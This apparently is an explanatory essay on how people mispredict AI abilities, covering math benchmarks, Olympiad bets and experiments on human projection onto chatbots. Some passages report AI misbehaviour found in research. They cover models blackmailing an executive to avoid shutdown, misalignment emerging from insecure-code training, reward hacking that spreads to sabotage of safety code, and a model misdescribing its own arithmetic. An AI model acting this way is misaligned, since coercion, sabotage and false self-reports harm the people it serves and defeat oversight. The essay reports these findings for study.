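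The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage accepted a related bet in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even.

The bet has a year left. AI systems can now often complete large software projects, so the task involving 10,000 lines of code looks within reach. But three of the ten tasks require AI to produce Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays, and Nobel-worthy discoveries. Marcus wins if all three are still unmet, even if AI completes the other seven. His position therefore depends less on common sense than it did in 2020.

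### Hofstadter changes his mind

Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, criticized Google's translation program in 2018 with an example in Bar-Hillel's style. The example described a couple's house with his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French uses the same word for "his" and "her" before "car", so the program's French translation mentioned the same car twice. Hofstadter thought that good translation required understanding and that machines were far from having it.

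In June 2022 Hofstadter published nonsensical questions that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter concluded that there were no concepts behind its words. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* replied that the answers were partly due to how he asked. When the instructions allowed GPT-3 to answer nonsense with "yo be real", it did so. A commenter compared it to a student who bluffs through an exam because the teacher presumably wants an answer, and added that a model that has given one silly answer continues in the same style.

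A year later Hofstadter had changed his mind. In an interview Kim published in *Doug Hofstadter*, he said that his beliefs about machines were collapsing and that he found the prospect of AI surpassing people terrifying. He had once expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years. Now he was torn between thinking that machines would eclipse humanity in five years and thinking it would take twenty.

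He explained the old estimate by his experience of programming around 1960, when "the slightest typing error" could ruin a program. Artificial intelligence seemed to him the art of making very rigid systems act as if they were fluid. This is mechanomorphism in his own words, though he was recalling it decades later. He also said that he would never have expected deep thought from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. (A language model does have a loop of a kind, because every word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.)

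Hofstadter now disagrees with Bender and Koller about meaning as well. He thinks that symbols have meaning when they track things in the real world consistently over a long time, and that chatbots' words increasingly do. He called the opposite view "misleading", while pointing out that ChatGPT had recently offered him a proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd. (Take *n* = 1.)

### Fluent, tactful and bad at counting

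Sceptics mostly underestimated how well machines would use language. A related expectation, common in films and everyday talk, was that an intelligent machine would be logical, literal and unable to recognise tone. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* traces this to the idea that a thinking machine must be a person without certain qualities, usually warmth and inspiration. Screenwriters for *Star Trek* made the same assumption in 1966, when they had the logical Mr. Spock lose a game of three-dimensional chess to Captain Kirk and call Kirk's inspired play illogical.

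Language models nearly reversed the expected order, writing fluently before they were reliable at common sense or arithmetic. The essayist Gwern observed in 2020 that GPT-3 was witty and poetic but weak at common sense, and called this a new twist on Moravec's paradox. GPT-3 could write parodies on request but got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right. As late as 2024, well-known chatbots miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". They receive text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter, so they do not have direct access to the spelling.

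Tone turned out to be one of language models' strengths. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 medical questions from a public internet forum. The evaluators rated 45% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers who wrote much shorter answers, so the comparison favors the chatbot, but a literal-minded machine would have scored much lower. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognizing hints, false beliefs and indirect requests, though it did worse than people at recognizing a social blunder.

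A forecaster who assumed in 2018 that a system trained on human writing would write like a human would have predicted much of this correctly, because training rewards a language model for continuing text as its human authors did. Those authors joked, consoled and flattered far more often than they multiplied four-digit numbers.

### Knowing what people want

Older warnings about AI often involved a machine that carries out a request disastrously. In a parable Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007, someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building. Because nothing in the device represents what the person values, it blows up the building, and the explosion throws her out. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made such warnings less convincing, since it could explain what was wrong with a plan like this about as well as a sensible person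 could. He inferred that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues had overestimated how hard it would be to get human values into a form a machine could use.

They replied that they had never expected a capable AI to be ignorant of what people want. They worry that it will not care, a concern Yudkowsky and Soares restate in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the same distinction in 2014, before the dispute began. He considered a machine that makes people happy by implanting electrodes in their brains, and wrote, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." It would implant the electrodes anyway, because its goal was to make people happy, not to do what its programmers had meant.

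This answers the claim that a model's good judgment in conversation proves it safe, but it does not fully answer Barnett, who accepted the distinction. He argued that if a model can make good judgments about outcomes before it becomes dangerous, its designers can use those judgments as a target when they train other systems. Earlier writers had mostly worried about how anyone would write such a target down. Yudkowsky's side doubts that the judgments would remain reliable once a powerful system was searching for plans that score well on them, and no experiment with present models can settle that.

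Tests have since shown that a model can recognize an act as unethical and still do it. In June 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models noted in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. The researchers had closed off most other options, so these figures do not measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

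### When the human comparison works

The blackmail result seems to support projecting human motives onto machines, since a desperate employee might do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such projection to old pulp magazine covers that show insect-like aliens carrying off beautiful women. The artists imagined themselves as the alien, found the woman attractive, and never asked why a giant insect would. Chess programs support their point, since Deep Blue played to win without wanting to.

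Unlike the alien or Deep Blue, a language model is trained on an enormous record of how people behave, including stories about machines that resist being switched off. It can behave like someone with a motive whether or not it has anything like the feeling. In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic proposed that a model first learns to imitate many characters from text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, it makes sense to predict an assistant's behaviour by asking what sort of character would do the things it was rewarded for in training.

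Two experiments from 2025 fit this theory. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it gave users insecure computer code without telling them it was insecure. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, recommending, for instance, that AI enslave humanity. When the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class on security, the model hardly ever gave such answers. The code was equally bad in both cases, but a person who wrote it would be untrustworthy only in the first.

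That explanation is easier to give in hindsight, and researchers surveyed before the results came out failed to predict them. The second experiment is stronger evidence because the comparison with people suggested a remedy in advance. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to sabotage other work, including code for safety research in 12% of trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, much as the rules of a party game allow lying, it cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

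The comparison is much less useful for predicting how a model reaches an answer. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the model combines the results to get 95. When asked how it did this, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. It had learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but it had learned its actual method through practice at predicting answers.

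Abilities that usually come together in people can occur separately in language models. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined a concept correctly 94% of the time, but they often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly. One model correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. A student who defines a concept well can probably apply it, because people who misunderstand a concept usually get the definition wrong too.

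## Mathematics, 2021 to 2026

Forecasts about mathematics are easier to score than forecasts about language, because an answer or a proof is either correct or not, while critics can dispute whether a fluent answer shows understanding. Many forecasters also gave numerical predictions, and most of these were too low.

### The MATH benchmark

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. The best model solved 6.9% of them. Among the people the group tested, a computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

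In August 2021, Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict the best machine score on the MATH dataset in each of the next four Junes. They expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. On 30 June 2022, Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which scored 50.3%. Barnett (2021) put a similar question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and the answer in January 2025 was 94.8%.

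One reader, admitting the benefit of hindsight, later pointed out that forecasters could have checked how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks. The best score on the language test LAMBADA had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Steinhardt's own forecast, made in July 2022 for June 2023, was much more accurate. He considered separately how much models might gain from greater size, more mathematical training text, better step-by-step reasoning and better ways of choosing among several answers. The actual score, 69.6%, was slightly below his central estimate.

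### A gold medal at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students nine hours to solve six problems. In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, began discussing whether a machine would win gold by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Yudkowsky ended up giving this a probability of more than 16% and Christiano less than 8%.

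Yudkowsky reasoned that few people had worked seriously on programs that prove theorems, so one good idea might be enough, as it had been for AlphaGo. Christiano agreed that there had been little investment and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He first gave a 4% chance of gold by the end of 2025. He then went through ten past contests, imagined how a very strong program would do on each problem, and noticed that four solutions had sometimes been enough for gold. This persuaded him to double his estimate to 8%. He kept his estimate at 4% for a machine solving the hardest problem of any year.

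In 2022 a tournament asked the gold medal question of experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent general forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts put the probability of gold by 2025 at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. The participants were too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain these figures.

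In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Epoch AI (2025) notes that the contest had only one hard problem instead of the usual two, though that one was exceptionally hard. Both models failed to solve it. The year was therefore unusually favourable for winning gold, a possibility Christiano had allowed for.

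A forecaster who gave an outcome an 8% chance is not proved wrong when it happens. One way to compare two forecasters is to take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit over Christiano and log₂(0.16/0.023) = 2.8 bits over the superforecasters. If there had been no gold medal, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits over Yudkowsky. One bit is too little to show who understands AI better, and Christiano thought it reasonable for people not to change their minds much because of it.

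A year later, the contest was no longer much of a test for the best AI systems. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported in July 2026 that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100%. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

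### FrontierMath and the mathematicians

By late 2024 the leading models could solve nearly all of the problems in the MATH benchmark. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a replacement with hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take specialists hours or days. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, such as a large number or a matrix, and guessing has less than a 1% chance of success. None of the six leading models tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

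Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the hardest problems and thought that in the near term only a specialist could solve them, or someone like a graduate student in a related field, perhaps with help from AI and algebra software. AI World quotes his prediction that the problems would "resist AIs for several years". Its 2025 account of Tier 4, a still harder set, also quotes the mathematician Igor Pak, who thought some problems would be solved within five or ten years and others might take 50.

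Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, also asked mathematicians when AI would do research. Tao thought AI was very unlikely to work unassisted within three or four years, because people would first need much more experience working alongside it. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years.

AI models solved most of the FrontierMath problems in less than two years. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the first three tiers and 38% on Tier 4. On a later version of the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4.

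OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of the problems, which is a fair reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. But access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4, where it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen.

### Open problems

In 2026 AI began to settle mathematical questions that nobody had answered, unlike benchmark problems, whose answers are already known. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several. In May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge published a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture gives a condition under which a polynomial map should always have a polynomial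 inverse.

The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer the blog considered this forecast too cautious, though the case turned out to be somewhat ambiguous.

On 6 October OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release of 722 manuscripts from an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, obtained with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out.

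Lists of successes give little information about how often AI fails. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao complained, "Successes are announced and failures are not." A rough success rate is available for the October release. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that month in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or advanced roughly 9% of them.

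Adamczewski and Bloom measured the success rate under fixed conditions. They chose 68 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős for their interest and difficulty, and gave each of five AI systems $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other systems solved none. Solving two open problems for about $20,000 is remarkable, but the same model had scored 98% on Tier 4.

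The table gives the main forecasts with the reasons their makers offered.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, August 2021 | MATH: 12.7% in June 2022, 52% in June 2025 | Not recorded | 50.3% in June 2022, 94.8% by January 2025 |
| Yudkowsky, November 2021 | Olympiad gold by 2025: over 16% | Little effort so far, so one idea might be enough | Gold in July 2025 |
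| Christiano, 2021–2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025: under 8% | Few past contests looked winnable | Gold in July 2025 |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MATH: slightly over 69.6% in June 2023 | Separate estimates of likely improvements | 69.6% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025: 8.6% | Not reported | Gold in July 2025 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% | Not reported | Gold in July 2025 |
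| Tao, November 2024 | Hard FrontierMath problems resist for several years | They need specialist knowledge | 87% on the first three tiers by mid-2026 |
| Tao, late 2024 | Unassisted research within 3–4 years very unlikely | People and AI must first work together | AI solved some open problems unassisted in 2026 |
| Borcherds, late 2024 | AI overtakes researchers in about ten years | Chess programs never hit a wall | Still open |

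### How the systems worked

Companies have not published full accounts of their strongest models, but the main ingredients are public. The most important is training on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't require anyone to show the model a good solution. If a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, its average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

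The Chinese company DeepSeek described a version of this method in January 2025. The method raised one model's score on a hard American competition from 15.6% to 71%. The model's written reasoning became much longer during training, because attempts in which it tried several approaches and rechecked its steps were more often correct.

A system can also make many attempts at the problem it is trying to solve. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

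1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 100, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 87%. But about 98 of the 100 attempts will be wrong, so the method is useful only if there is a way to identify a correct one.

The programming language Lean can do this for proofs. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and theorems already checked. Lean cannot check whether the code expresses the question people meant to ask, so a person still has to read the theorem's statement. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, wrote its proofs in Lean and was trained on the ones that passed. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

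### What the low forecasts assumed

One would most expect forecasters to assume that mathematical research needs human insight. Epoch AI describes the view that AI will never do certain kinds of mathematics because it does not truly understand. This is projection of method if its only ground is that mathematicians rely on understanding. But the view is reported secondhand, with no name or date, so it can't be scored as a forecast. Borcherds, who mentioned mathematicians who hold it, said they reminded him of strong chess players who had once told him that computers would soon stop improving.

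Steinhardt comes closest to saying that he judged how hard problems would be for machines by how hard they are for people. In 2022 he recalled being surprised by a forecast of over 50% on MATH, partly because most people would score lower. But he added this comparison a year after the forecast. In 2021 he had written that current scores were very low and that he expected the problems to be hard for machines, and the low scores alone could have led him to expect this.

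Christiano considered whether he was assuming that machines find the same problems hard as people do. He wrote that among people, solving the hardest Olympiad problems correlates fairly closely with winning gold, but "for machines it looks quite noisy", since some problems that students find hard can be solved by brute calculation. One reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gave the example of a 2005 problem that a machine with the right algebra routine can prove in one line. Christiano raised his probability because he allowed for this difference, but it was still rather low.

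Tao's reasons were mostly about data. A specialised field may have only a dozen relevant papers, and mathematicians "only publish our best proofs of our best theorems", so a model trained on those papers gets none of the failed attempts that graduate students learn from. He was right that failures are useful for learning, but a model can produce millions of its own by training on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI pointed out at the time that none of the mathematicians had mentioned this method, though it doubted whether the method would be sufficient.

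People usually do well in mathematics competitions years before they do research, and a forecaster might have assumed the same order for machines. The order held, but the gap was under a year. Evan Chen, an Olympiad coach interviewed by Epoch AI, remarked that a person needs years of background study to enter a new field. A language model has already read much of the literature by the time it can win a medal, which probably explains part of the difference. A sounder reason to expect a gap was based on the problems themselves and applies to any solver. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that problems with a single numerical answer often call for careful calculation along familiar lines, while research requires proofs.

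Most of the remaining forecasts were low for more ordinary reasons. Steinhardt's first forecasters expected scores to keep growing at a moderate rate, at a time when only a few models had attempted MATH. The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% on MATH in 2024, apparently because many had not taken account of Minerva. A group that Epoch AI surveyed about progress in 2025 was about right on FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some of its members had reasoned from how hard Cybench seemed instead of extending the existing trend.

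### From mathematics to AI research

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

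The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will speed up its own improvement in an "intelligence explosion" and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because matching the best AI researchers is easier than automating everything.

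The founders of AI made a similar inference when they took chess for the core of intelligence, but Deep Blue could do nothing else. Patel would be projecting the same human link between abilities onto AI if he assumed that anyone clever enough to prove such theorems could also do AI research. But the case for his forecast does not need that assumption. Deep Blue was built for chess, whereas Wei stressed that OpenAI did not win its Olympiad medal with a narrow, task-specific method. Models that prove theorems also write programs, so people can test whether the two abilities go together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, finds only a loose link. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability, but its 164 for software is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

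Results in AI research can be checked, as they can in chess and mathematics but not in most jobs. Researchers can see whether a program runs and whether a new training method raises a score, so the method that worked for mathematics might work for AI research too. Lean can often check a proof in minutes on an ordinary computer, but testing whether an idea improves a large model may take weeks on thousands of chips. Erdil argued in 2025 that AI research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on good ideas.

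If experiments take up a fraction *f* of a project's time and AI reduces the rest to zero, the project goes at most 1/*f* times as fast. With *f* = 0.6 that is 1.67 times, too small a speedup to count as an explosion. Patel's side can answer that a better researcher needs fewer experiments, or can learn more from small ones, so *f* would shrink too, though nobody has good measurements of how much.

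They also disagree about what progress in mathematics is evidence of. When FrontierMath appeared, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the state of AI "Moravec's paradox in disguise" (quoted on downes.ca), because models were approaching experts on difficult, neatly stated questions but could not do long, simple jobs that any employee could. In early 2025 Erdil used Moravec's evolutionary explanation to argue that machines should overtake people at abstract reasoning first. On that view, rapid progress in mathematics is unsurprising and is weak evidence about the rest of a researcher's work, such as deciding which question is worth a month of computing. But programming is as recent as any human skill, so by the same reasoning machines should master it early too, and it makes up a large part of AI research.

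## Experiments on how people predict machine performance

Few of the forecasters fully explained their reasons, so many of their assumptions can only be inferred. In an experiment, researchers can choose the tasks, measure how hard people find them, and record each prediction before revealing the result. Several groups have done this since 2023, mostly by asking members of the public about chatbots.

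### Problems that are hard for people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that problems hard for humans are also hard for a machine. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, while the adults averaged 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly all the adults solved.

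In the main experiment, participants answered ten problems each and estimated the chance that either a randomly chosen person (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911 participants) had answered each one correctly. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus. For every ten-point increase in difficulty, the estimates fell by about 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's true success rate hardly changed. Participants gave ChatGPT roughly a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Their average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which is almost exactly right, but they overestimated how much its success depended on difficulty.

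Participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than most people, and strong performers lose less on hard problems. Its gentler slope therefore doesn't mean that they projected only half of the human pattern onto it. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates of human performance fell by 3.5 points for every ten points of difficulty, nearly the same as for ChatGPT.

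Participants applied the same assumption when they learned from examples. In a second part of the experiment, 809 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one of the hardest problems, saw it succeed or fail on a different problem that was either very easy or very hard for people, and then revised their estimate. In the study's regression estimates, a success on the hardest examples raised the estimate about 13 percentage points more than a success on the easiest, and a failure on the easiest examples lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on the hardest.

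Nobody had told the participants that the usual link between difficulty and failure did not hold for this model and these problems, so it was reasonable for them to start by assuming it did.

### From one answer to the next

People who rely on a chatbot must usually guess from a few answers how it will do on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how these guesses can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who recognizes the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets only right answers. If the user concludes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong.

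To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise the estimate. People kept their original estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change someone's mind.

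Some participants explained their answers. One wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question", which is reasoning from human difficulty. Another wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", which is mechanomorphism because it relies on the stereotype of the computer as a calculator. But Llama-2 70B got a line of sums wrong, even though it correctly answered an economics question about income and spending. People who saw the economics answer became more confident that it would get the sums right.

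Vafa and colleagues found that stronger models can do worse than weaker ones on the questions where people choose to rely on them. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their beliefs, and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight other models. A model scores *b* for a right answer and α(1 − *b*) for a wrong one, where *b* is a person's belief that the answer will be right. They divided the total by its maximum, so a model scores 1 if people foresee perfectly which answers will be right. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers and represents a more cautious user. α is 1 for someone who relies on a model only when at least 50% sure it will be right, and 99 for someone who insists on being 99% sure.

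For the 50% user, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models (0.569) and the much weaker Alpaca had the lowest (0.466). For the 99% user the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379, but GPT-4 was still ahead for a user who insisted on 90%. These figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 was the worse choice, because the gap at 99% is tiny, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think. The warning that people can become overconfident about a strong model is still sensible.

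A small additional test is more directly relevant to projection. Participants predicted whether people and language models would answer chemistry and logic questions correctly. When participants were confident that an answer would be right, people's answers were right more often than the models'. The way participants generalized fitted people better than models, at least for these two kinds of question.

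### One ability or several

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that people expect an AI system's strengths and weaknesses to vary less than a person's. If people simply projected human abilities onto AI, they would expect about the same variation in both. The study's 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers had chosen AI systems whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners.

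Participants who never saw their partner's results expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. Those who did see the results still overrated the AI slightly after all 16 sets. They also expected its scores on the four topics to rise and fall together much more than another person's, although the true correlations were similar.

This is an exaggerated form of the projection of linked abilities. Participants treated the AI as having one general intelligence that made it good or bad at everything, a belief they held less strongly about people. They may have taken the idea from fictional computers that know everything. Kelly and colleagues also found that participants' views of their own performance influenced their expectations of another person more than their expectations of the AI, so they were not simply imagining themselves in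 the machine's place. This result fits Epley and colleagues' theory of perspective taking.

### Measuring projection

When a question has no right answer, people seem to put themselves in the machine's place. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens, worth real money, to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted the average choice of the chatbot GPT-4o when it made the same decisions on behalf of a human user.

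The study measures projection with a number *r*. If people's own choices average *a* and the AI's average *a* + *b*, the model supposes that people predict

*a* + *r* × *b*.

An *r* of 1 means that people predict the AI accurately, and an *r* of 0 means full projection, where they expect it to choose exactly as people do. Suppose people give away 40 tokens on average, the AI gives 70, and people predict that it will give 46. Then *b* = 70 − 40 = 30, and the prediction is only 6 tokens above the human average, so *r* = 6/30 = 0.2.

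The estimates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. These are six of the nine problems:

| Problem | People's average | GPT-4o's average | Average prediction | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give away some of 100 tokens | 27 | 49 | 32 | 0.20 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens, which double for the recipient | 29 | 64 | 33 | 0.11 |
| Bet some of 200 tokens on a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 123 | 97 | 0.16 |
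| Bet some of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of three times the stake | 32 | 12 | 36 | 0.15 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (percent) | 57 | 10 | 51 | 0.13 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 24 | 49 | 0.08 |

The second betting problem reveals a weakness in the measure. GPT-4o bet fewer tokens than people did, but people predicted that it would bet more. By the definition above, *r* would be about −0.22. The study instead reports 0.15, because it calculates *r* from distances without regard to direction:

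distance from people's average / (distance from people's average + distance from the AI's average).

In the other eight problems, people adjusted in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

Participants also projected their own tastes. Someone who gave away ten more tokens than average in the first problem predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more than others predicted. In a follow-up study, 300 other people predicted human choices and projected their own tastes to a similar degree. Their predictions were much more accurate, though, because the average person does resemble other people.

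People who used AI at least two days a week, or paid for a subscription, predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than others did, and there was no good evidence that they projected their own choices onto it less. This doesn't show that practice at prediction would be useless, because people rarely have a reason in ordinary use to guess what a chatbot will do and then check.

Low values of *r* can also partly reflect a reasonable inference. The participants knew that the chatbot was choosing for a human user, so they could expect it to choose roughly what a user would want. The result also depends on the model. With some other chatbots, a few of the average predictions were closer to the AI's choices than to people's. Because the study is about preferences rather than skill, it bears more on the projection of motives than on mistakes about which tasks a machine can do.

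### A name, a logo and a black box

If people project because a machine seems human, describing it in less human terms should reduce the projection. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by having participants assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI. After each problem, participants learned whether their choice had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

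Someone who ranks every solver on a single scale of ability cannot arrive at the policy of using the AI for hard problems and people for easy ones. They would infer that an AI that is better than people at the hard problems has more ability, and so should be better at the easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, a person who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will eventually use it either for everything or for nothing.

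Fifty-nine participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and appeared to type out its answers. Another 58 saw a "black box" described without reference to anything human. At the end, each participant chose who would solve a final batch of ten easy and ten hard problems. In the Morgan group, 34% assigned every problem to the AI, compared with 15% in the black box group. Fewer participants chose the best policy with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

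The first result is more reliable than the second. An earlier round with 309 participants had also found that fewer people gave everything to the black box, but not that more of them chose the best policy. The researchers suspected that participants had not realized which problems were hard for people, so in the second, smaller round they labelled the two types "grade school" and "high school". The improvement in policy choice appeared only in that round. Participants also had little reason to look for the best policy, which would produce an average of 14.4 correct answers on the 20 final problems, compared with 13.2 from giving them all to the AI.

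Anthropomorphic wording alone may have very little effect on people's views of AI. In a 2026 experiment, 815 people read realistic passages about language models or recommendation systems, some with anthropomorphic language and some without. The wording made no substantial difference to their views. A separate text about the dangers of AI did change people's views, so the questions could detect a shift.

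This is evidence against a simple version of Drew McDermott's warning about wishful names, that a misleading word is enough to mislead the reader. But McDermott was mainly worried about programmers who use such names for years, and the experiment tested the effect of one short reading. Its participants also gave general opinions, while Dreyfuss and Raux recorded decisions about particular tasks and changed the name, logo and animation along with the wording.

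### Reactions to strange mistakes

A chatbot that usually gives good answers can still lose users if it makes a mistake that no sensible person would make. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to a stock of answers checked by people. When the match fails, the user gets a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which baby food is best. Both replies are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

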